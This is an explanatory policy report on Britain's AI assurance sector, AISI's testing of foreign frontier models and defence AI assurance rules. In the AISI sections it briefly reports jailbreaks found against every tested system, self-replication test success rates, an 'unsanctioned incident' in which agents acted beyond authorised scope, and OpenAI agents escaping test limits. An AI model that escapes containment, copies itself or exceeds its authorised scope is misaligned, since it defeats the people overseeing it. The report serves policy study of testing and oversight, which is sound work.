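# National security and regional industrial policy as reasons for building a national AI assurance industry

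## What AI assurance is and how the case for a national industry arose

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. It includes technical tests of the system, audits of the organisation that built or runs it, and reports and certificates that communicate the results. The idea comes from accounting, where outside auditors check a company's books for people who cannot inspect them. It has since spread to cyber security, product safety and quality management, as the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) explains.

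Since 2021, British governments have also treated assurance as an industry that Britain could build and whose services it could export. Some advocates also argue that a domestic industry would protect national security and bring jobs and growth to the regions. Britain has made this case more explicitly than other countries.

### A hospital buys a diagnostic system

Suppose a hospital wants software that reads chest X-rays and marks those that may show cancer. The vendor reports that the software finds 94 of every 100 cancers. The hospital cannot tell from that number whether the software will do as well on its own scanners and patients, how many healthy people it will flag, or whether it misses more cancers in women than in men. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, identified two problems here in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021).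 The information problem is how to obtain reliable evidence about the system, and the communication problem is how to present that evidence in a form the buyer can use.

To get the evidence, an assessor collects scans that the vendor did not use in training and for which doctors have already confirmed the diagnosis. The assessor runs the software on them and counts the missed cancers and false alarms, overall and by sex, age and ethnic group. The count by group is a bias audit, which the UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* defines as a check of a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias. Because the hospital needs to know more than the software's accuracy on the day of the test, the assessor also reads the vendor's records to learn the software's intended use, who watches its performance after installation, and what happens when the vendor changes it.

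How much an assessor can conclude depends on what the vendor hands over. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry in charge of AI policy until July 2026, describes a range from "white box" access, in which the assessor examines the model's inner workings, to access to documents alone. With documents alone, an assessor can confirm that the vendor has a procedure for catching errors but cannot determine how often the software makes them. Vendors withhold material to protect trade secrets, and sometimes because they do not know what an assessor needs and fear exposing too much.

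The assessor then compares the findings with a standard, where one exists. The British Standards Institution, for example, sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets, and it uses an international standard, ISO/IEC 24027, to measure bias consistently. A measurement standard does not specify how much error is acceptable. For a medical product, the hospital decides how many missed cancers are too many jointly with the medicines regulator, which applies medical-device rules to AI software.

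At the end, the hospital receives a report. A good report lists the software version tested, the scans used, the results for each group of patients and anything the assessor could not check. The hospital may also get a certificate. If the vendor later updates the software, the hospital needs a new test.

### Who tests, and who checks the testers

The vendor will have run many of these tests before offering the product for sale, and the hospital's staff may repeat some of them. Both are in-house assurance. In-house testers have the best access and know the system well, but the vendor's testers work for a company that profits from a good result. Cooper, who summarised DSIT's focus group research for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, reports that members of the public distrusted checks made only by profit-seeking developers and gave as much weight to who did the checking as to what the checks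 covered. Only 35 people took part, so this is just an indication of public opinion. Third-party assurance addresses this distrust by giving the work to an organisation that neither built nor uses the system.

Governments also test AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a state research body that studies and tests the most capable general-purpose models, sometimes before their release. DSIT described AISI's scope as the security risks of advanced AI, "as opposed to assurance across the entire AI value chain", so it would not test the hospital's X-ray software. Its main customer is the government, and its advice can be unwelcome. In November 2026 it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could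 outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Certification is a formal statement that a person, process or product meets a standard. Accreditation is a formal finding that an organisation is competent and impartial enough to test or certify, which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation called "checking the checkers". In Britain the accrediting body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. If the X-ray vendor wanted a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, it would go to a certification body that UKAS had assessed. For the hospital, the certificate would be evidence that the vendor runs its AI work in an orderly way, but not that the software finds cancers.

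Much of this apparatus is still missing for AI. DSIT reported in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that Britain had no fully active certification schemes for AI assurance in November 2024. Ten months later some certificates of competence existed, but none came from a UKAS-accredited body, and DSIT found their quality hard to judge. UKAS has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

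### The case for a British industry

The UK government made the industrial argument for AI assurance before much of an industry existed. In September 2021 it wrote in its AI strategy that assurance was likely to become "a significant economic activity in its own right", and that Britain's strength in legal and professional services gave it the potential to excel. On 8 December 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published the roadmap that the strategy had promised. It modelled the roadmap on the British cyber security industry, which in 2019 had 43,000 full-time staff and added almost £4 billion to national output. It also pointed out that the main international standards for quality management and information security grew out of British ones. The Centre hoped for a thriving assurance sector within five years.

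These documents were about growth and the adoption of AI. The fuller argument, which added national security and regional policy, came from outside government. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a briefing for the incoming government, argued that a British assurance industry could win a large share of a new world market while supporting "national security and regional industrial strategy". Both writers were researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The Social Market Foundation and the UK Day One Project published the briefing in July 2024.

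Supporters of a national AI assurance industry argue that businesses, public services and consumers will hold back from AI they do not trust, and will trust it only if someone can show that it is safe, secure and reliable. They therefore expect demand for the tools that show this to grow, reaching $276 billion a year worldwide by 2030 on the forecast they used. They say that no country has yet captured that market, and that Britain has a head start because it has AISI, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and Google DeepMind, and young companies such as Mindgard, Advai and Holistic AI. If the state helps these companies early, they argue, Britain will earn the revenue, its AI systems will be safer from attack and failure, and some of the growth will reach places outside London.

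Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways's argument is about the market for AI assurance technology, which is wider than assurance as the hospital would understand it. It also includes techniques for aligning AI systems with their developers' goals, secure hardware, and tools for marking AI-generated content. They acknowledged the difference and noted that many of these technologies did not yet exist. But a country could be good at auditing and have no secure chip industry, so strength in one part of the category is weak evidence about the rest.

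The argument contains three separate claims, each of which could be true without the others. The market claim is that demand will be large and that British firms can win a good part of it. Most of its steps are empirical, and the evidence for them in 2024 was thin. On trust and adoption, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had found that over a fifth of organisations planning to introduce AI named uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility as a barrier. A tester can only partly relieve that uncertainty, because it concerns the law. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways cited a survey in which 93% of Americans had concerns about self-driving vehicles. Surveys like these do not measure how many more would adopt AI if an independent assessor had examined it. Participants in DSIT's later focus groups judged technology partly by familiar brands and word of mouth as well as by certificates,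 which suggests that assurance has substitutes.

Whether Britain has a head start is also a factual question, and the paper is more tentative about it than its summary implies. It called safe AI "perhaps the UK's major comparative advantage" in the field, but then recommended that the government commission a study which would, among other things, compare Britain's advantages with those of the United States, the European Union, China, Japan and South Korea. The claim needed that comparison as evidence. Some of the evidence the paper did offer is only loosely British. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London but has an American owner.

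The security claim is that criminals, terrorists or hostile states could steal a poorly protected AI system and use it to attack Britain, and that AI the armed forces rely on could fail and kill soldiers or civilians. Both dangers are plausible, but the remedy for theft is mostly better security at the companies that hold the models, so only the second is plainly a matter for testers. Neither danger explains why the testers should be British, since a country can buy tests from abroad, as it buys the models. The case for a national industry needs a further premise, such as that foreign firms could not be allowed to see military systems, or that another government might cut off access to foreign testers. Assurance that a state wants done by organisations under its own jurisdiction and control is called sovereign assurance. Whether foreign testers are unavailable or unsafe is an empirical question,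 but how much to pay to insure against losing them is a judgement that market forecasts cannot settle.

The regional claim is the most tentative. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways expected London and the South East to receive many of the gains. Their one example of another place that might benefit was Bristol and Bath, which has many cyber security firms and where investment in security tools for AI "could lead to significant growth". Researchers can check whether firms would settle or expand there, but whether a job in Bristol deserves more public money than the same job in London is a political choice.

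### Economic grounds for support, and the usual objection

Industrial strategy is government action meant to change which industries a country has or where they are. An economist would first ask why private firms would not build a worthwhile industry without help.

One reason is that a firm cannot charge everyone who benefits from its work. If a laboratory finds a reliable way to test diagnostic software for bias, competitors will copy the method, and the patients who benefit from safer software will pay the laboratory nothing. The laboratory will therefore spend less on such research than would be best for society. DSIT made a related point in 2025, describing market incentives to invest in new assurance methods as weak.

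Another difficulty is that buyers may be unable to judge the quality of an audit. The hospital hires an assessor because it lacks the expertise to evaluate the software, and that also makes it hard to evaluate the assessor. If a careful audit and a careless one look alike, the hospital will tend to buy the cheaper, and careful firms will have to lower their standards or leave the market. Weak tools can evidently reach the market already. DSIT cited research by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, indicating that as many as 38% of tools for governing AI may use metrics that could result in harm.

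The first firms in a new trade also bear the cost of developing methods, training staff and explaining to customers what they are selling, perhaps while foreign rivals are already past that stage. DSIT found that British assurance firms train AI auditors in-house because outside courses cost too much and have little practical use. Competitors can then hire those auditors. Temporary support can help young firms through this period, but it is worth the money only if they later survive without it and the eventual gains exceed the cost.

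Only the argument from learning costs directly supports having the industry at home. Accreditation helps buyers who cannot judge quality, whether the auditor is British or German. When good methods spread to competitors, some of those competitors are abroad, so British taxpayers get only part of the benefit of the research they paid for. The spread of methods is still a reason to fund research, and perhaps to share the cost with other countries.

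Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways listed more practical obstacles: firms do not know what the rules will be or which tools customers will want, and they hesitate to invest in research while demand is weak. The state causes much of the uncertainty about rules and can reduce it at little cost by deciding what they will be. Weak demand is harder to interpret. Buyers may underrate assurance because they do not understand the risks, which is DSIT's view, or they may have decided that it is not worth the price.

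The standard objection to industrial strategy is that governments are bad at choosing what to support. Officials usually know less than investors about which products will sell. Companies lobby for support, and ministers find it awkward to stop paying for a project they have praised. Some of the money goes to firms that would have done the same work anyway. A programme can therefore look successful but have little additionality (the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the policy).

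Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wanted most of the public money to go into pull mechanisms, such as prizes, which pay out only when someone achieves a stated result, and they wanted private donors to match it. Taxpayers would then not pay for failed research, but a committee would still have to decide which problems deserve a prize, and a team could win one with a product that nobody buys. The briefing proposes that a group of officials from several departments set the priorities, drawing on AISI's technical expertise. That expertise should help with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because AISI tests them. It is likely to help less in the wider market, where specialised assurance firms find many of their customers in finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals.

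### From market report to the end of DSIT

The government took up the market claim within months. On 6 November 2024 DSIT published its first survey of the British assurance market, which it valued at about £1 billion, and promised to help it grow. On 3 September 2025 it published the roadmap for third-party assurance, whose measures included work towards a recognised profession and an £11 million innovation fund. DSIT's stated reasons were confidence in AI, adoption and growth. It did not make a separate case based on national security or the needs of particular regions, although Imperial College London lists the adoption of AI in defence and security among the government's reasons for supporting third-party assurance. DSIT still called the market nascent and the quality of its services unclear, less than a year and a half before the 2021 roadmap's five-year period was due to end.

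Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, and news broke on 21 July that his government was breaking up DSIT, the industry's sponsor, as Civil Service World reported in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, gave AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office, support for emerging industries to an enlarged business department, and policy on local growth to a new unit called No.10 North. The security, market and regional parts of the case for an assurance industry therefore each went to a different part of government. The fact sheet did not explicitly assign AI assurance policy to any of them. On 6 August Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, was still asking ministers to confirm where DSIT's teams would go, according to Civil Service World's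 *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026).

Work on the roadmap continued. A meeting on 28 September 2026, which the trade association techUK announced as *One year on* (2026), covered the progress of the consortium that DSIT had promised, chaired by BCS. But Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways had wanted a well-publicised programme under a named Secretary of State so that investors would believe the government's interest would last, and two years later that post no longer existed.

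## Testing foreign AI models as a matter of national security

Most of the powerful AI models used in Britain belong to American companies, and many of the best downloadable models come from China. The British government has little say in how these models are built, but it has to deal with what they make possible, such as a criminal of modest skill breaking into a hospital's network. Testing is meant to help the government manage these risks in three steps. The state gets access to a foreign model, its experts measure how far the model could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons and whether people could lose control of it, and somebody uses the findings to fix the model, warn those at risk or decide against buying it. AISI has done this work since November 2023, which is long enough to judge which steps work in practice.

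### What a test needs

The value of testing a foreign model depends heavily on the kind of access the tester has. If the tester uses the model over the internet, as a customer would, the model runs on the developer's computers and the developer can cut off access at any time. If the model refuses to discuss nerve agents, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. Testing a version without safeguards would resolve this, but for most leading models only the developer can supply one. The exception is open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters, so a tester can run them on its own machines for as long as it likes.

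AISI gets early access to closed models by agreement. Narayan (2025), a junior technology minister, told Parliament in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute tested models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" and had tested over 30. He gave the same total six months later, in April 2026. Ministers will not routinely say which models AISI is testing, so outsiders cannot work out what share of important releases it sees in time.

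Testing also requires people who know how to break into a network or grow a virus and are willing to work for a civil service salary. Narayan (2026), speaking as Minister for AI on 12 October, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that AISI now has over a hundred technical experts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count this recruitment among the institute's main successes because private companies pay more.

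Testers also need computing power, though this need is less obvious. In spring 2026 AISI had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network under controlled conditions, from reconnaissance to full control. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that the model completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, and all 32 in three of them. It did better when AISI gave it more computing power, so a tester on a small budget would have underestimated how dangerous the model would be in the hands of a well-funded attacker. The test also overstated the danger in one respect, because AISI gave the model explicit instructions and access that a real attacker would have to work for.

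Secure premises must now contain the model being tested, as well as keep sensitive methods and hazardous knowledge away from outsiders. On 28 July 2026 AISI had an "unsanctioned incident" during its own cyber testing. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI compared the event with recent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, and warned that capable agents in research settings may act beyond their authorised scope. AISI said that active monitoring, which it may introduce for future tests, would have revealed the behaviour sooner. Any private laboratory doing the same work would also need this kind of containment, which would add to the cost of entering the business.

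### What AISI has measured

The cyber results are the most detailed. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing up to late 2025, models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The institute also found that the length of cyber tasks models could finish unaided, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months.

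The pace has since increased. AISI's directors briefed the prime minister on the growing risks on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports from their letter that the doubling time for task length had fallen to under five months by February, and that the strongest models released since then are improving faster still (Woollacott, 2026). If task length doubles every five months, it grows more than fivefold in a year, compared with a little less than threefold at the old rate.

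For biology and chemistry, AISI compares models with specialists and studies whether the models help untrained people do laboratory work. Models already outperform researchers with doctorates on some tests of scientific knowledge. These scores are weaker evidence of danger than the cyber results, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and evaluators cannot responsibly continue an experiment to the point of making a weapon.

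Loss of control is even harder to test. As technology secretary, Kyle told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that ministers had to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Testers cannot stage a disaster, so they look for the skills a model would need to cause one. One such skill is self-replication, in which a model copies itself to another computer. Success rates in AISI's self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These tests measure ability in a simplified environment and give little evidence of whether a model would try to copy itself in ordinary use.

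The AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared open and closed models, and this comparison may matter most for policy. On cyber tasks, AISI found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If this pattern holds, in roughly half a year criminals will be able to download open models with the cyber capabilities AISI finds in closed American models today, and remove their safeguards. Testing the closed models early gives defenders that time to prepare.

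### What people did with the findings

AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, and suggest fixes to the developer, which can act on a finding most directly. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested. It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to AISI, because developers also have their own testers and commercial reasons to avoid a scandal.

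Developers can also decline the advice. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* transcribes a House of Lords exchange from June 2026 in which a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch. The peer said that some of these could have yielded instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models. Anthropic may have fixed some of the weaknesses before the release, but it made the decision to release.

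A government can warn about AI models without the developer's consent. On 15 April 2026, as the Mythos results were causing alarm, two ministers explained in an open letter to British businesses, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that models were becoming capable of work that had previously required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. But warnings only help if recipients patch their systems, and the state has been slow to protect its own. In November an attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The prime minister said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigations were continuing.

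The last use of a test is to inform a purchase, where the state has more power because it can refuse to buy. The best-documented British example concerns telephone equipment.

### The Huawei precedent

In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. British operators wanted to use Huawei's equipment, and the government wanted someone to examine it first. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held high-level British security clearance.

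Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that Huawei's own employees were checking its products. The government responded in 2014 by creating an oversight board. Its chair was a senior official from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and later the head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. Huawei, government departments and British telecoms operators also had seats. Outside auditors checked each year whether the testing centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters.

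The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code, which is better access than AISI usually gets to a closed model. They found a great deal of bad engineering. In its 2019 annual report, the oversight board described one product that contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. An engineer who repaired a flaw in one copy could easily leave it in the others. The centre also struggled to confirm that the code it had read was the code running in British networks. The board concluded that it could give only limited assurance that the risks were manageable. The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

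These findings went to the operators, who could fix or work around particular faults. They also shaped the government's first decision, in January 2020, to allow Huawei into the new 5G networks but keep it out of the most sensitive parts and cap its share of the rest at 35%. Six months later, ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. They did so because the United States had cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology and the National Cyber Security Centre no longer felt able to vouch for equipment built with substitutes, not because of any new discovery in Banbury.

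A decade of testing gave Britain detailed knowledge of the product, but an American decision about chips had more influence on the outcome. Inspecting the code also could not have shown whether Britain should trust a supplier that answers to the Chinese government. The centre did succeed in getting deep access, which shows that a state can do so when a foreign company badly wants its custom and the buyers have alternatives. Britain has less leverage over AI developers, because they have customers everywhere and British businesses would be unhappy to lose the best models.

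### When access depended on Washington

In 2026 the American government twice intervened in British users' or testers' access to American models. In June President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may go to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) judged that the result was a licensing system in practice.

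On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Asked to explain the policy, a senior American official began, "Because they're American companies". The official said the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received them.

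Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had made available only to a group of American organisations, and it said it was working with the US government to widen access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. In the House of Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about a report that AISI had not received Anthropic's latest model. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, his officials pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the previous week.

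On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give Britain early access without going against the White House. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, but that is the interval between the two newspaper reports, and AISI may have gone without Mythos 5.1 for longer.

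If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, it grows by about 8% in 17 days, so the interruption would have given attackers little head start. A single new model can jump well ahead of the trend, though, and AISI could not know in September that the delay would be short. The White House had only made a request, but after June a company had good reason to think that an order might follow.

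The American position had some justification, because a government that learns of a model able to break into its networks will want to repair them before more people handle the model, and each additional tester adds some risk of a leak. But Britain has the same interest in protecting its own networks. If American agencies always test first, Britain will have less time to prepare, and the delay will be longest for the most dangerous models.

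### What a British law could change

AISI has no legal power to demand a model. *Government responds on governance of AI* (Radmore) summarised an early promise by ministers to put the institute on a statutory footing and consult on rules for the few organisations that build the most powerful systems. By July 2025 the emphasis had changed. When an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark, then a technology minister, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). That is a sensible answer for software that reads hospital X-rays, but it does not help with a general-purpose model that a criminal uses from abroad, because no British regulator supervises that use.

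Pressure for a law grew after the incidents of summer 2026. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah's science committee wrote to Narayan about OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test in July (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan gave a speech on 12 October, the day after news of the American reversal. He said "We will legislate wherever necessary," but did not commit himself to a bill in that passage. He compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created the first factory inspectors because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. Those inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, which AISI lacks; it has the expertise to inspect but needs permission to do so.

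After receiving AISI's letter in November, Burnham called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage their risks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also promised to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen the rules for essential services and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government's description of the bill includes no requirement for developers to hand over their models.

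A legal power to require testing would help if a company preferred not to co-operate. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, and most developers would probably accept a short test to keep the market. But this power would not have solved the problem of September 2026. If American law forbids an export that British law demands, an American company will obey its own government and, if necessary, stay out of Britain. Britain would then have neither the product nor the test, while foreign attackers might still be able to use the model. Even so, the power might strengthen Britain's position in negotiations, and AISI would no longer depend on the goodwill of the companies it judges.

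### How much of this has to be national

Advocates use the security claim to justify a national industry, but the evidence so far concerns a single state laboratory. To support their conclusion, they have to show that the testers must be British, that allies could not do the work, that private firms must do some of it, and that those firms must serve customers other than the state.

Supporters of a domestic testing capability can point to the autumn dispute, in which the American government openly put American systems first. British testers can decide for themselves what to look for, including weaknesses in systems that no other country uses, and can work with classified information. The AI Security Institute says it cannot publish all its methods because its work is too sensitive. British testers also give ministers advice that does not come from a company or a foreign government with an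 interest in the result.

Britain already had a domestic tester in September 2026 but lacked access to the model, so more testers would not have helped. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that some uses, especially in critical national infrastructure such as power and water, will require sovereign assurance from domestic firms that meet a high standard. The word "sovereign" can mislead, because a British firm with vetted British staff may still reach the model through a foreign developer's servers, in which case the state does not control the test. Full control requires a model held on Britain's own machines, which for now means an open-weight model or one that a supplier has agreed to install there. There is still a good case for domestic skill, because without it Britain could not test foreign models when it had access, or study open models during the months when it did not.

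Allies can easily share much of the work of testing AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, its software for running tests, and other national institutes use it, including the one in the United States. In May 2026 the institute agreed with its Australian counterpart to exchange research findings and good practice, and in June Britain issued a joint statement on AI safety with Germany. If each country tested everything alone, scarce experts would waste time repeating one another's work.

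But Germany and Australia depend on the same American companies for access. The United States could fill the gap, but it is also the country that interrupted access. American agencies could share their results without sharing the model, which would meet many British needs. Britain would have to trust that the results were complete, though, and intelligence services sometimes keep a weakness secret so that they can use it themselves. A reasonable compromise is to rely on allies for methods and routine results and keep enough skill at home to check the most important ones. That skill also gives Britain something to offer allies in return. The November offer to open AISI's expertise to other countries would be worth little if Britain only passed on American findings.

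A state laboratory is better placed than private firms to run the most dangerous tests. It can hold secrets, it has no shareholders, and developers may show a government what they would not show a consultancy. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, said companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that checking was a job for democratic institutions.

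The argument for firms is mostly about volume. A hundred experts trying to keep up with frontier models cannot also examine every system that a ministry or a power company wants to install. Narayan treats the two as complements. In an exchange published by Westminster Brief, he listed AISI and "a wider AI assurance sector" as separate parts of the government's approach. Firms can also pay higher salaries than the civil service can, and so keep some people in Britain who would otherwise leave. The Huawei centre suggests that who employs the staff matters less than one might expect, provided that the state vets them, sees the results and can refuse to buy. Some private firms are therefore useful to security, but the state could contract them without first creating a large industry.

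The security claim is weakest as a justification for an industry larger than the state's own demand. One argument for a larger industry is familiar from arms manufacturing. Government orders come irregularly, and a firm that also tests software for banks can keep its specialists employed between them. It also spreads the cost of equipment over more customers and sees more kinds of failure. In an emergency, the state could call on specialists who normally do commercial work.

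A commercial assurance industry can supply testers for national security work only if both need the same skills. Someone who tests a bank's chatbot for security holes could probably help to test a military one, but someone who audits a recruitment tool for bias or certifies a company's management procedures would be little help in measuring whether a model can take over a network. A growing commercial sector may also hire away the experts that AISI needs. If the worry is that good people will be idle between contracts, the government could pay a few firms a retainer to stay ready, at a cost it can calculate in advance. Public demand is already substantial, as the latest Budget allocated £500 million to a package that includes testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

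National security therefore gives Britain good reason to pay for AISI and for some vetted private capacity alongside it. The amount of private capacity needed depends on how many systems the state has to test and whether they resemble the ones commercial customers buy.

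## Defence, intelligence and police bodies as users and first customers

The second security argument for assurance is that an army gains little from software its soldiers are afraid to use, and can lose lives if they trust it too much. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a Ministry of Defence report on how the armed forces and defence agencies govern AI, says that without proper assurance they risk using systems before they are safe or after the opportunity has passed. Evidence that a system works is therefore part of military capability, much as aircraft maintenance is.

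Advocates of a national industry can argue that armed forces, intelligence agencies and police need evidence from AI testing more urgently than most buyers. These bodies could therefore be the first customers of British testing firms, which would later sell the same skills to banks and hospitals. That depends on whether the security bodies and police buy tests or do their own, and on how much of what a firm learns in secret work it can use for civilian customers.

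### From a requirement to approval

The Ministry of Defence's main rules for AI are in its directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which covers everything from weapons to personnel management. The Ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

The directive's examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance pictures, and the Ministry is now trying to buy such software. The Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, a tender notice of September 2026, invited bids for software that detects military objects for a swarm of autonomous drones operating over land. The entry of the same name in Stotles' tender database lists the value as £2.5 million.

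Under the directive, the project team first defines the conditions in which the software has to work, called its operational design domain. For a drone, these might be daylight, open farmland, a range of heights and a particular camera. The team then analyses the hazards, such as mistaking a tractor for a tank, and sets performance targets. It has to consider how well the present method performs. If human analysts find 85 of every 100 vehicles in the same footage, the team may argue that software that does at least as well is acceptable.

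In conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. An AI system learns what a camouflaged vehicle looks like from labelled pictures, so nobody writes code for that requirement. The Ministry therefore requires the team to show that the training method and the data together fulfil the requirement's purpose, and much of the evidence is about the pictures.

The team needs three separate sets of images. Developers train the software on the first and use the second to decide when to stop training. A separate group keeps the third for an independent check. The images should come from cameras like the drone's and cover the full range of conditions. Rare vehicles may need to appear more often than they do in reality, or the software will not learn to recognise them. Artificial images need extra care because software can pick up features that a person would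 not notice. The forces have to collect much of this material themselves, and the UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* describes an exercise that did so.

Testers then try the software throughout its intended conditions, at their limits and beyond them. The drone's software does not have to find vehicles in a blizzard if it was not designed to, but it still has to behave safely in one. Testers also have to consider that an enemy might corrupt the training data or paint a vehicle to deceive the software. If they ran the tests on a different computer from the one in the drone, they have to work out how that affects the results.

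Companies in the drone competition face their first tests on the AI Model Arena, a shared platform that the Ministry of Defence introduced in November 2025 in *Launching the AI Model Arena*. The Ministry developed it with Advai, a British assurance company, and a government investment fund. It can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, and it went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. The Ministry planned about four weeks for this stage. Companies that scored well would then spend two weeks working with military users and more realistic data, with further development planned for early 2027.

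Who can approve a use of AI depends on the risk that remains once the safeguards are working, judged by the likelihood and severity of harm. The Army or another service can approve uses with minor or moderate ethical risk. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments, and severe or critical ones go to the Ministry's Second Permanent Under Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI that contributes to the use of force gets special attention, so the same software could be easier to approve for marking vehicles on an analyst's screen than for guiding an attack.

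Someone has to monitor the software in service and withdraw it if its behaviour goes outside the agreed limits. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, by the American think tank CSIS, warns that a system which tested well can fail six months later because enemies adapt and conditions change. The Ministry of Defence requires monitoring only "at an appropriate rate". Britain also has no separate procedure for buying AI, so officials buy it using assumptions developed for hardware.

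### How firm the rules are

JSP 936 has no dependability scale or general pass mark. Each project's risk owner judges whether the evidence is good enough. A cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the requirements in June 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and how people interact with the AI.

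Some of this discretion is unavoidable, since an acceptable error rate for a logistics planner would be too high for a weapon. Civilian rules are no more specific. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 British and EU documents on AI assurance in public services and found that they call for testing but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies. In the United States, *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) used a fictional targeting system as an example and concluded that the Pentagon's core guidance on software testing covers AI properly only when officials add separate guidance.

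A flexible rule needs skilled people to apply it. The Ministry of Defence reported in October 2025 that finding them was the greatest challenge in every part of the organisation. It said its implementation of responsible AI was at "a formative stage".

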